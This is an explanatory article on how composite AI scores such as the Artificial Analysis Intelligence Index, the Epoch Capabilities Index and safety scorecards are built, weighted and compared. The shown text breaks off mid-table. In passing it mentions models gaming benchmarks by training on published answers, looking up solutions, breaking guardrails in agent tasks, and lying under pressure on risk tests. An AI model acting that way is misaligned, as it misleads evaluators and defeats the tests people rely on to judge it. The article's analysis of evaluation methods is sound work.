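# Composite scores for AI safety and capability evaluations: how they are built, gamed and used

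## What a composite score is and where AI evaluation uses one

A composite score, or index, is a single number calculated from several separate measures. University league tables and the United Nations' Human Development Index are familiar examples. Testing companies, research institutes and advocacy groups publish composites that combine many test results, or the judgements of several experts, into one score for an AI model or company. Buyers consult these scores when choosing between models, and researchers use them to measure how fast AI is improving.

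On 28 October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a score of 58, which combines its results on nine tests. Going by the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the tests contain a little over 5,100 tasks and questions, from repairing open-source software to solving problems in research physics. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report of the launch by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Opus 5.5 as the leader on three of the nine tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on two science tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, but its overall score was only 46. No model led on all nine tests,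 so the order at the top depended partly on how Artificial Analysis combined the results. Claude Fable 5.2 soon took first place with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### Why people want one number

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models get nearly everything right, which happens quickly, the benchmark no longer separates them and researchers call it saturated. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that appeared in 2023, from the index as saturated. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, experts with doctorates score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web search. The company's catalogue now marks fifteen tests as "legacy", several of them earlier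 versions of tests it still runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, across the field, models improve faster than evaluators can replace their tests.

A chart of one benchmark therefore flattens out within a few years. A composite can keep tracking progress because its maker replaces tests that have become too easy with harder ones or, as the research institute Epoch AI does, links old tests to new ones using models scored on both.

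The number of results is another reason to use a composite score. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. Readers who form an overall impression from fifty percentages are also weighting them, but without knowing how, and different readers will weight them differently. When a composite score's weights are published, readers can at least debate them.

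Among the ten highest scorers at the launch of version 5, the average cost of a task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1, IT之家 reported. A buyer deciding whether the more expensive model is worth it has to weigh performance against price, which is easier with one score than with nine separate results.

### The terms

The measures that go into a composite are its *components*. A component may be an expert's letter grade or a benchmark result, such as the 68% that Opus 5.5 scored on HLE-Diamond, a set of a thousand hard academic questions. A *profile* is the list of component scores before anyone combines them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's profile includes 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 37% on HLE-Diamond, 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes. Some researchers prefer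 to report only a profile. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, for example, presents a method that rates models on 18 separate dimensions. Others report a composite as well. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka shows each model's official total next to his own four-part profile and warns readers not to reconstruct the total from the profile.

*Normalisation* puts components measured in different units on a common scale. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Most of the other tests produce percentages. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5. A *weight* is the number by which a component is multiplied before the components are added together. AA-Briefcase carries 15% of the index and GDP.pdf, a test on long professional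 documents, carries 5%. A ten-point gain on AA-Briefcase, after normalisation, therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, while a ten-point gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5.

A weighted average is a *compensatory rule*, meaning a high result on one component can make up for a low result on another. Under a *floor rule*, failing one component decides the outcome regardless of the others. For example, a driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, even if they park perfectly. The Intelligence Index includes a floor rule in AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office tasks across several business applications. A model that breaks a guardrail gets zero for that task, however many of its objectives it completed. The index as a whole is still compensatory, so a model can make up for these zeros with high results elsewhere.

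A *latent ability* is a quantity that analysts cannot observe directly, so they estimate it from results on many tests. Examination boards use a technique called item response theory to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes applying it to AI models.

An *ordinal scale* gives only the order, so the finishing places in a race do not show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Readers tend to treat test percentages as an interval scale, though the step from 90% to 95% may take far more ability than the step from 50% to 55%.

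*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A "reasoning" test whose answers circulate online may mostly measure memory. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains why validity is a particular difficulty for safety tests. Nobody stages a biological attack to find out whether a model helps, so evaluators measure a proxy, such as whether the model can supply relevant information. *AI Measurement Science* argues that benchmark designers often work without any formal notion of validity. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant abilities, risks and conditions of use that the components test. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text, so its coverage is poor for a buyer who needs a model to understand spoken Japanese.

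*Gaming* means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, or while improving it much less. The clearest example is training a model on the published answers. A *held-out test* is one that the evaluator keeps private or leaves out of the score to serve as a check. According to IT之家, 60% of the weight in version 5 rests on private questions or hidden answers. A *harness* is the software around a model in a test: its tools, memory, prompts and limits. The AA-Briefcase harness gives every model a tool for running code and up to 500 turns per task, but no internet connection. A harness with more tools or higher limits could produce a different score from the same model.

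### Three kinds of composite

Capability indices rank models by what they can do. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that places the abilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale. The two indices can rank the same models differently. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Intelligence Index scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 60 for Claude Fable 5, while Epoch scored Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161. Both gaps are small enough that they may be little more than noise.

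Safety and risk indices measure harmful behaviour and weak safeguards in AI models. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, launched one in late 2025 as part of a public dashboard. Its Risk Index averages six tests, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions) and lying under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both of the dashboard's capability rankings but ninth on risk, which is a good reason not to treat a capability index as a measure of safety.

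Company scorecards grade the organisation behind the model. The best known is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies across six domains, such as governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on the American grade-point scale, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. Many of the components are judgements about policies and conduct, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

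### Four steps

Every composite goes through the same four steps, and each offers its own way to go wrong.

The maker first chooses the components. Artificial Analysis chose nine tests, the Center for AI Safety chose six, and the Future of Life Institute chose 37 indicators of responsible conduct. A poor choice leaves out something the reader needs to know or counts one ability several times.

The evaluator then scores each component. A program can check whether code works. Artificial Analysis uses language models to judge office reports, and the Future of Life Institute uses human judges. A faulty or new grader can change a score even if the model hasn't changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of its graders and updated one set of tasks in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

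The third step is to normalise the components, whether they are Elo ratings or letter grades. If the maker stretches the range of one component, it affects the composite score more than its published weight indicates.

Last, the maker combines the components, usually with some kind of average. An average can look acceptable even when one component records a dangerous failure.

### Four uses

People use composite scores in four ways: to rank models or companies at one date, to track change over time, to judge whether a model or company passes a threshold, and to steer behaviour through reward or publicity. A score needs different properties for each use, so working well for one is weak evidence that it will work for another.

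Ranking models at one date requires giving them the same tests under the same conditions, and the tests must be hard enough to spread out their scores. The index's maker can change half the tests the next month without affecting that ranking. Artificial Analysis has done roughly that, with at least five versions of its index between June and October 2026.

Tracking progress over time requires a stable scale, and frequent revisions make an index less suitable for it. The top score on the Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 arrived in January 2026, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported, but no model had become worse. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) still described the index as a metric for "assessing model intelligence and tracking AI progress". Version 5 then re-scored only the newest models, and Globaia,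 which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis also seems to have concluded that the Intelligence Index was unsuitable for tracking. It launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, and its *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to show change over time and the Intelligence Index to show the current leaders. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses Epoch's own index for tracking, as one of four measures.

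Company grades are harder to compare over time. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and 2.28, a C, the following July. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, the number of indicators rose from 35 to 37, and a ninth company was added. Given these changes, the 0.03 drop is not evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse, even though its letter grade fell.

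A threshold needs a number that means something on its own. Epoch AI says that only comparisons between models are meaningful on its index, and that the values may shift slightly whenever it adds data. A rule that required extra safeguards above 160 could therefore start to apply to a model that hadn't changed. An average can also hide a high score on a single test. Suppose one model scores 30 on each of six risk tests, while another scores 18 on five of them and 90 on the sixth. Both average 30, so any threshold on the average would treat them alike. A regulator would hardly want that if the sixth test concerns help with dangerous viruses.

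A composite score can steer companies only if the easiest way to raise it is also the behaviour its maker wants. The Future of Life Institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure", and it lists what each company could do to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Composite scores do attract publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades to a general readership, and PYMNTS notes that Anthropic and Google both cite the Intelligence Index. The effect on companies' conduct is much less clear. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions of the safety index, but the July edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if certain dangers came close.

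## Turning test results into one number: scaling, weights and averages

Artificial Analysis publishes the formula for its Intelligence Index, so anyone can see how a model's test results are combined into its total score. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

| Category | Test | Tasks or questions | Weight | Index points per task |
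|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | varies (Elo rating) |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | 3,000 | 10% | 0.003 |
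| | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | same 3,000 | 5% | varies |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

The last column is each test's weight divided by its number of tasks. It shows how much the index rises when a model goes from failing a task on every attempt to solving it on every attempt.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, supplies two components of the index, so the nine tests give ten components in total. The share of questions a model answers correctly has a weight of 10%, and one minus its hallucination rate has a weight of 5%.

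Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. The equally weighted average of these scores is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

### Putting the results on one scale

Nine of the ten components are already shares between 0 and 1. Only the Elo rating from AA-Briefcase needs converting, and the full formula from Artificial Analysis is

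clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. A rating of 500 or less therefore earns nothing, and a rating of 2,500 or more earns full marks. The company pins GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, to a rating of 1,000, which converts to 0.25.

A model's Elo rating depends on its opponents, so refitting the ratings after a new model is added can shift the ratings of models that haven't changed. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses in the index on the date it adds a model. The rating on the model's own page can keep changing, which is one reason Raschka warns against reconstructing the total. Freezing keeps a model's score steady, but two models added months apart have ratings from different rounds of fitting.

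A test's scoring rule also affects its scale. AutomationBench-AA uses a floor rule, under which a model earns the percentage of objectives it completed only if it broke no guardrail, a condition that was true when the task began. FrontierCode similarly gives an attempt zero if it fails even one blocking check or if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution.

GDP.pdf is stricter still, because an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 13. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it would pass about 25% of its attempts. At 95%, it would pass about 51%, so a 5-point improvement on the criteria would raise the component score by 26 points. Criteria for the same document are probably somewhat correlated, which would reduce the effect, but a percentage from GDP.pdf clearly isn't the same kind of quantity as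 a percentage from HLE-Diamond, where each question is either right or wrong.

### The exchange rate in a weighted average

Once the components are on a common scale, the index is a weighted mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the components, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model loses one point on test i. The total falls by wᵢ. A gain of d points on test j raises it by d × wⱼ, so the total is back where it was when

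d = wᵢ / wⱼ

This ratio is the exchange rate between the two tests. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a statistical study of composites such as university league tables, also treats the ratio of two weights as a rate of substitution. In the Intelligence Index, a model that loses one point on FrontierCode can make it up with 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or 3 points on GDP.pdf.

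Weights are easier to judge when expressed as exchange rates between tasks. Few readers have a view on whether physics research deserves 10% of an intelligence index, but a physicist could argue about whether one more solved problem in CritPt, the physics test, should count as much as 25 more correct answers on HLE-Diamond. The table above gives this rate because both tests carry 10% but CritPt's hard subset has only 40 problems. The rate may be reasonable, since a CritPt problem can be much harder than an exam question.

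The Elo conversion also determines how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. A rise of 100 rating points becomes 5 points on the common scale and adds 0.75 to the index. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. If AA-Briefcase uses that scale, a model that goes from even with a rival to winning 64% of their comparisons gains as much on the index as it would by solving five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

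Gains on other tests can also offset broken guardrails. Suppose a model completes every objective in AutomationBench-AA but breaks a guardrail in a fifth of the tasks. The floor rule removes all credit for those tasks, but the test carries only 5% of the index, so the total falls by only one point. A gain of about seven points on FrontierCode would more than make up for that loss.

In a weighted mean, a point on one test always offsets the same number of points on another, whatever the scores. The mean treats every component as an interval scale, so rising from 20 to 21 on a test adds as much to the composite as rising from 95 to 96.

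### Why a weight is not an influence

A test with a weight of 15% doesn't necessarily decide 15% of the ranking, though most readers assume it does. If every model scored 80 on a test, the test would have no effect on the order, even if it carried half the weight.

How much a component separates the models depends on how widely their scores spread. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, and its square is the variance. When the components are uncorrelated, Paruolo and colleagues show that component i supplies this share of the variance of the composite:

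wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

where σ is a component's standard deviation. Take two tests with weights of one half each. Scores on the first have a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores on the second have a standard deviation of 2. The first term is 0.25 × 400 = 100 and the second is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The first test therefore supplies 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, although the published weights are equal. To give the tests equal influence, the maker would have to give the second ten times the weight of the first.

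Correlations between components also affect how much each one counts. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally in judging staff. She puts all three on scales with the same standard deviation and gives each a weight of one third. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching matters almost three times as much as publications, because administration scores partly repeat teaching scores.

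The same authors checked six real composites and found such gaps in most of them. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher-student ratio had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence, when the influences are scaled to add up to 100%. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but holding the first constant would have cut the variance of the index by 67% on average, compared with 9% for the second. The authors called the weights in the 2009 Human Development Index "little more than cosmetic". They ran from 11% to 33%, yet all four components had about the same influence, because they were so strongly correlated that each ranked countries in much the same way.

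Changing the weights doesn't always solve the problem. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each component its declared importance. For four of the five indices they tried, some of these weights were negative, which would penalise a country or university for a good result.

A test's influence on an AI index depends as much on which models are compared as on the formula. A test that separates weak models from strong ones can have a large influence across a whole leaderboard but almost none among the top ten, where all the models score close to full marks. The scale also matters. If Artificial Analysis divided Elo ratings by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the spread of AA-Briefcase scores would double, at least for ratings within the clamp's limits. A lead of 100 rating points would then add 1.5 points to the index instead of 0.75, although the published weight would still be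 15%.

Published weights reliably show how many points on one test offset a point lost on another. To work out which tests decide the ranking, readers also need the spread of scores on each test and the correlations between tests.

### Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum

Two other rules let high scores offset low ones less than a weighted mean does. The geometric mean multiplies n components together and takes the nth root. The weighted version raises each component to the power of its weight before multiplying. The minimum rule uses only the lowest component.

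Model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests, and model B scores 65 on all three.

| | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 | A |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | 65 | B |
| Minimum | 30 | 65 | B |

Every row uses the same test results. Which of A and B is better depends on whether two excellent results make up for a poor one, and that can't be determined from the test results.

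The geometric mean still lets a gain on one test make up for a loss on another, but the size of the gain needed depends on the scores. To make up for a small loss on test i, a model needs about (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ) points on test j for each point lost. Model A would need about three more points on a test where it scores 90 to make up for one point lost on the test where it scores 30. Under the minimum, no gain on A's two strong tests can make up for a loss on the weak one.

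For example, Mistral Large 4's four category scores have an arithmetic mean of 26, a geometric mean of 23.7 and a minimum of 13.

The best-known change of averaging rule is probably the Human Development Index's move from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. The United Nations wanted to make it harder for a country to offset poor health or education with high income. Paruolo and colleagues found that the three components of the new index had nearly equal influence, and that an arithmetic mean would have left them just as balanced. The change therefore affected how far one component could make up for another, but not the balance of influence among them.

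A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and the formula that converts Elo ratings to scores gives a zero to any model rated 500 or below. The geometric mean also depends on where the maker sets the zero point, and Elo ratings have no meaningful zero. Ratings of 900 and 1,500 convert to 0.2 and 0.5, so the stronger model has 2.5 times the score of the weaker. If the maker subtracted 700 instead of 500, the scores would be 0.1 and 0.4, a ratio of four. The gap is 0.3 both times, so the change doesn't affect the stronger model's advantage under an arithmetic mean, but it increases that advantage under a geometric mean.

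The minimum ignores every score except the lowest, so it would tie model A with a model that scored 30, 31 and 31. One unlucky result on a small test can also set the entire score. These are reasons to choose the rule with a particular decision in mind.

### How a third model can reverse two others

The Elo formula uses fixed limits of 500 and 2,500. Many makers of composites take the limits from the data instead, using min-max scaling:

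x = (X − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Min-max scaling gives the worst model on each test a 0 and the best a 1. Paruolo and colleagues describe it as the most common approach. When the limits come from the models being compared, adding a new model can change the order of two others in the composite ranking.

Suppose model A scores 80 and 60 on two tests, and model B scores 70 and 66. The plain averages are 70 for A and 68 for B. Now suppose we add a third model, C, apply min-max scaling and average the two tests with equal weights.

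| Scores of model C | A after scaling | B after scaling | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 62 | (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.83 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.92 | B |
| 75 and 0 | (1.00 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.95 | (0.00 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.50 | A |

A's and B's scores are the same in both cases, and C never comes close to winning, but C's scores change how much a point on one test is worth relative to the other. In the first case, scores range from 20 to 80 on the first test and only from 60 to 66 on the second, so one point on the second test is worth ten on the first. B's six-point lead on the second test therefore outweighs A's ten-point lead on the first. In the second case, the ranges are 10 points on the first test and 66 on the second, so one point on the first test is worth 6.6 on the second, and A's lead outweighs B's.

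Standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, has the same weakness. It also puts B ahead in the first case and A ahead in the second.

Fixed limits prevent this kind of reversal and let readers compare scores from different dates. But they require choosing a sensible range in advance, and that range can become outdated as models improve. Two models above the upper limit would tie even if one performed much better, so Artificial Analysis reserves the right to reset the limits.

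### Combining ranks instead of scores

The maker of a composite score can avoid the problem of differing scales by using only the systems' rank order on each test. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argue for this method in tests of language technology, where one task may be scored as a percentage and another on a scale with no upper limit.

Their toy example has three systems and six tasks, with lower scores better. System A has the best total, 16.72 against 20.23 for system C. Much of that lead comes from the third task, where scores run from 10 to 15, while no score on the other tasks is higher than 5. C is the best system on three of the six tasks and A on only two. Adding up each system's ranks instead puts C first with 11, ahead of system B with 12 and A with 13. Multiplying all the scores on one task by a hundred would not change the ranks, but it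 could change the order of the totals.

Adding up ranks is called the Borda count. Colombo and colleagues use it to approximate the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings on the separate tests. They use an approximation because the exact Kemeny ranking soon becomes impractical to compute as the number of systems grows.

Some leaderboards report a mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. If there are no ties, this puts models in the same order as their average rank, because a model ranked r out of N on a test beats N − r of the other N − 1 models.

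Colombo and colleagues also tested how well each method withstands bad data. They simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Ranking by the mean went badly wrong after they had corrupted two to five tasks, depending on how clear the true order was. A two-stage Borda count went badly wrong only after ten or eleven. The comparison somewhat favors ranks, because the corrupted scores were at least as spread out as the genuine ones, and usually more so, which gave them extra influence on the mean.

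On real leaderboards the difference was smaller. For GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language tests, both methods picked the same winner, and the full rankings had correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement. Some lower positions changed, and the system that was third on XTREME by the mean was sixth by ranks. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) aggregated results by score and by rank. Both methods placed EngGPT2 ahead of four other Italian models and behind GPT-5 nano. Reporting both takes little extra work, and agreement between them is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the scale.

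Ranks don't show how large a lead is. If one model scores 80, 80 and 20 and another scores 79, 79 and 70, the first wins by ranks because it is ahead on two of the three tests. It wins even though its one-point leads could easily be noise and its 50-point deficit on the third test is too large to be noise.

Averaging ranks also allows a third model to reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and length of output in the 57 subjects of MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge. In world history, Claude 3 Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5. The researchers then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, and this put GPT-3.5 ahead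 on average rank. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### What Arrow's theorem shows

Models can also be compared two at a time, with one placed above another if it does better on a majority of measures. The result for any pair then doesn't depend on a third model, but the results together may not form a ranking. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none can come first. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

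The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings escapes difficulties of this sort. His theorem applies when there are at least three alternatives and at least two rankings to combine. With models as the alternatives and tests as the voters, its conditions are:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of test rankings.
- The result is a complete ranking without cycles.
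- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single test decides the overall order whatever the other tests show.

No rule can meet all five conditions. The Borda count violates independence, which is why Llama 2 could reverse the order of two other models. Majority voting can produce a ranking with cycles. Ranking by one test alone meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth.

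If one model is ahead on every test, the Borda count, majority voting and any weighted mean on a fixed scale with positive weights all put it first, so the theorem doesn't show that every overall ranking is arbitrary.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the size of the gaps between models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings, and apply Arrow's theorem only to the second kind. A weighted mean on fixed scales orders two models by their own scores alone. In the example above, A's plain average is 70 and B's is 68 whatever C scores. To get that stability, the maker has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. Rank rules avoid that decision, and under min-max scaling the exchange rate depends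 on which models are in the comparison.

Real tests also don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so the first condition is stronger than a benchmark needs. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns that rule out cycles. In one of these, called single-peaked, the models can be arranged along a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then always gives a proper ranking and also meets the last three of Arrow's conditions.

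How often such patterns occur depends on what the measures are. With three measures of accuracy, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in every case the researchers checked on MMLU. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in 81% of cases. Even without a full ranking, the votes often give a useful answer. On OpenML, a separate collection of 80 datasets, majority voting produced a full ranking for 40. For another 21 it produced no full ranking, but one model still beat every other. Of the remaining 19, 18 allowed a shortlist.

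Cardinal benchmarks can be unstable for other reasons. *BenchBench*, a software package from Social Foundations of Computation (2024), measures how far a ranking moves after changes to the models or metrics that shouldn't affect it, such as adding weak models. Zhang and Hardt examined seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks and found that the more the order of the models differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking moved. This is partly expected, since a change of scale or rule can alter very little when every test ranks the models in the same order. But makers usually add tests to measure something the existing ones miss, and those tests are the most likely to rank the models differently.

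## Estimating one underlying ability from many tests

Averages and rank rules work best when every model has a score on every test. Nobody has all those scores for models released years apart. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so giving that test to GPT-5 would reveal very little. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, on which GPT-4o had scored about zero. An early edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and Epoch AI had 1,123 of the 5,733 possible scores, about a fifth.

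Averaging each model's available scores would favour models that took easy tests. Epoch AI avoids this by using item response theory, a technique that exam boards also use.

### How exam boards separate ability from difficulty

A raw mark depends both on how good the pupil is and on how hard the paper was. *Item response theory* separates the two. It gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, puts both on one scale, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the gap between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the formula is

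P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where e is about 2.718. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above, the chance is 73%, and two units above, it is 88%. One unit below, it is 27%. Plotted against ability, the chance follows an S-shaped line called the logistic curve. Elo ratings in chess use the same mathematics, so a pupil answering a question is like a player facing an opponent.

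The Rasch model treats all questions as equally good at telling pupils apart, which they rarely are. A two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* for each question, which sets how steep its curve is. With a steep curve, the chance of a correct answer rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small range of ability around the question's difficulty. Multiple-choice questions need another adjustment, because a pupil who knows nothing still gets some right by guessing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which fits a two-parameter model to AI models' answers, sets this guessing floor at 1/k for a question with k options, or 25% for a question with four.

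A question provides the most information about pupils whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the two-parameter model without guessing, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, but less than 0.05 when p is 95%. A saturated benchmark likewise provides little information about models that answer nearly every question correctly.

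### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most published results give a model's overall percentage on a benchmark and not its answer to each question. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore treat a whole benchmark as if it were a single exam question:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score the formula predicts for model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
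- C_m is the model's capability, the latent ability that becomes its index score.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. A model with C_m = D_b should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow one.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

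Only the scores are known at the start. Ho and colleagues have to work out every capability, difficulty and slope from them.

A small example shows how two models can be compared when they have no test in common. Take an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 88%, so its capability is 2 units above that test's difficulty. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B connects them by taking both tests. It scores 95% on the easy one, which puts it 3 units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard test must therefore be 4 units harder than the easy one, so C must be 2 units more capable than A.

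Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the estimates that fit them best. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. The program then adjusted them all together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The researchers used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to estimate 253 numbers. They left out models with fewer than four scores because these were too weakly connected to the rest.

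Epoch has since switched its public index to Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best estimate. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch now also takes each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, and rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

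Nobody sets weights for this index, but some tests still count for more than others. Suppose a model takes two tests of slope 1, and the formula predicts 50% on one and 95% on the other. In a least-squares fit, with the tests' difficulties and slopes held fixed, an extra percentage point on the first test raises the model's estimated capability about five times as much as an extra point on the second. Near 95% the curve is almost flat, so even a large change in capability would barely alter the predicted score. The same test can therefore strongly affect one model's index score and barely affect another's, whereas in the Intelligence Index each test has the same weight for every model.

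Treating each benchmark as one question also makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give its questions roughly double the weight. Fitting the model to individual questions avoids this but requires much more detailed data.

### Linking old models to new ones

Epoch AI's data on three maths tests (GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath) show the links between generations of models. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American competition, is much harder than GSM8K and easier than FrontierMath.

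| Model | Index score | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
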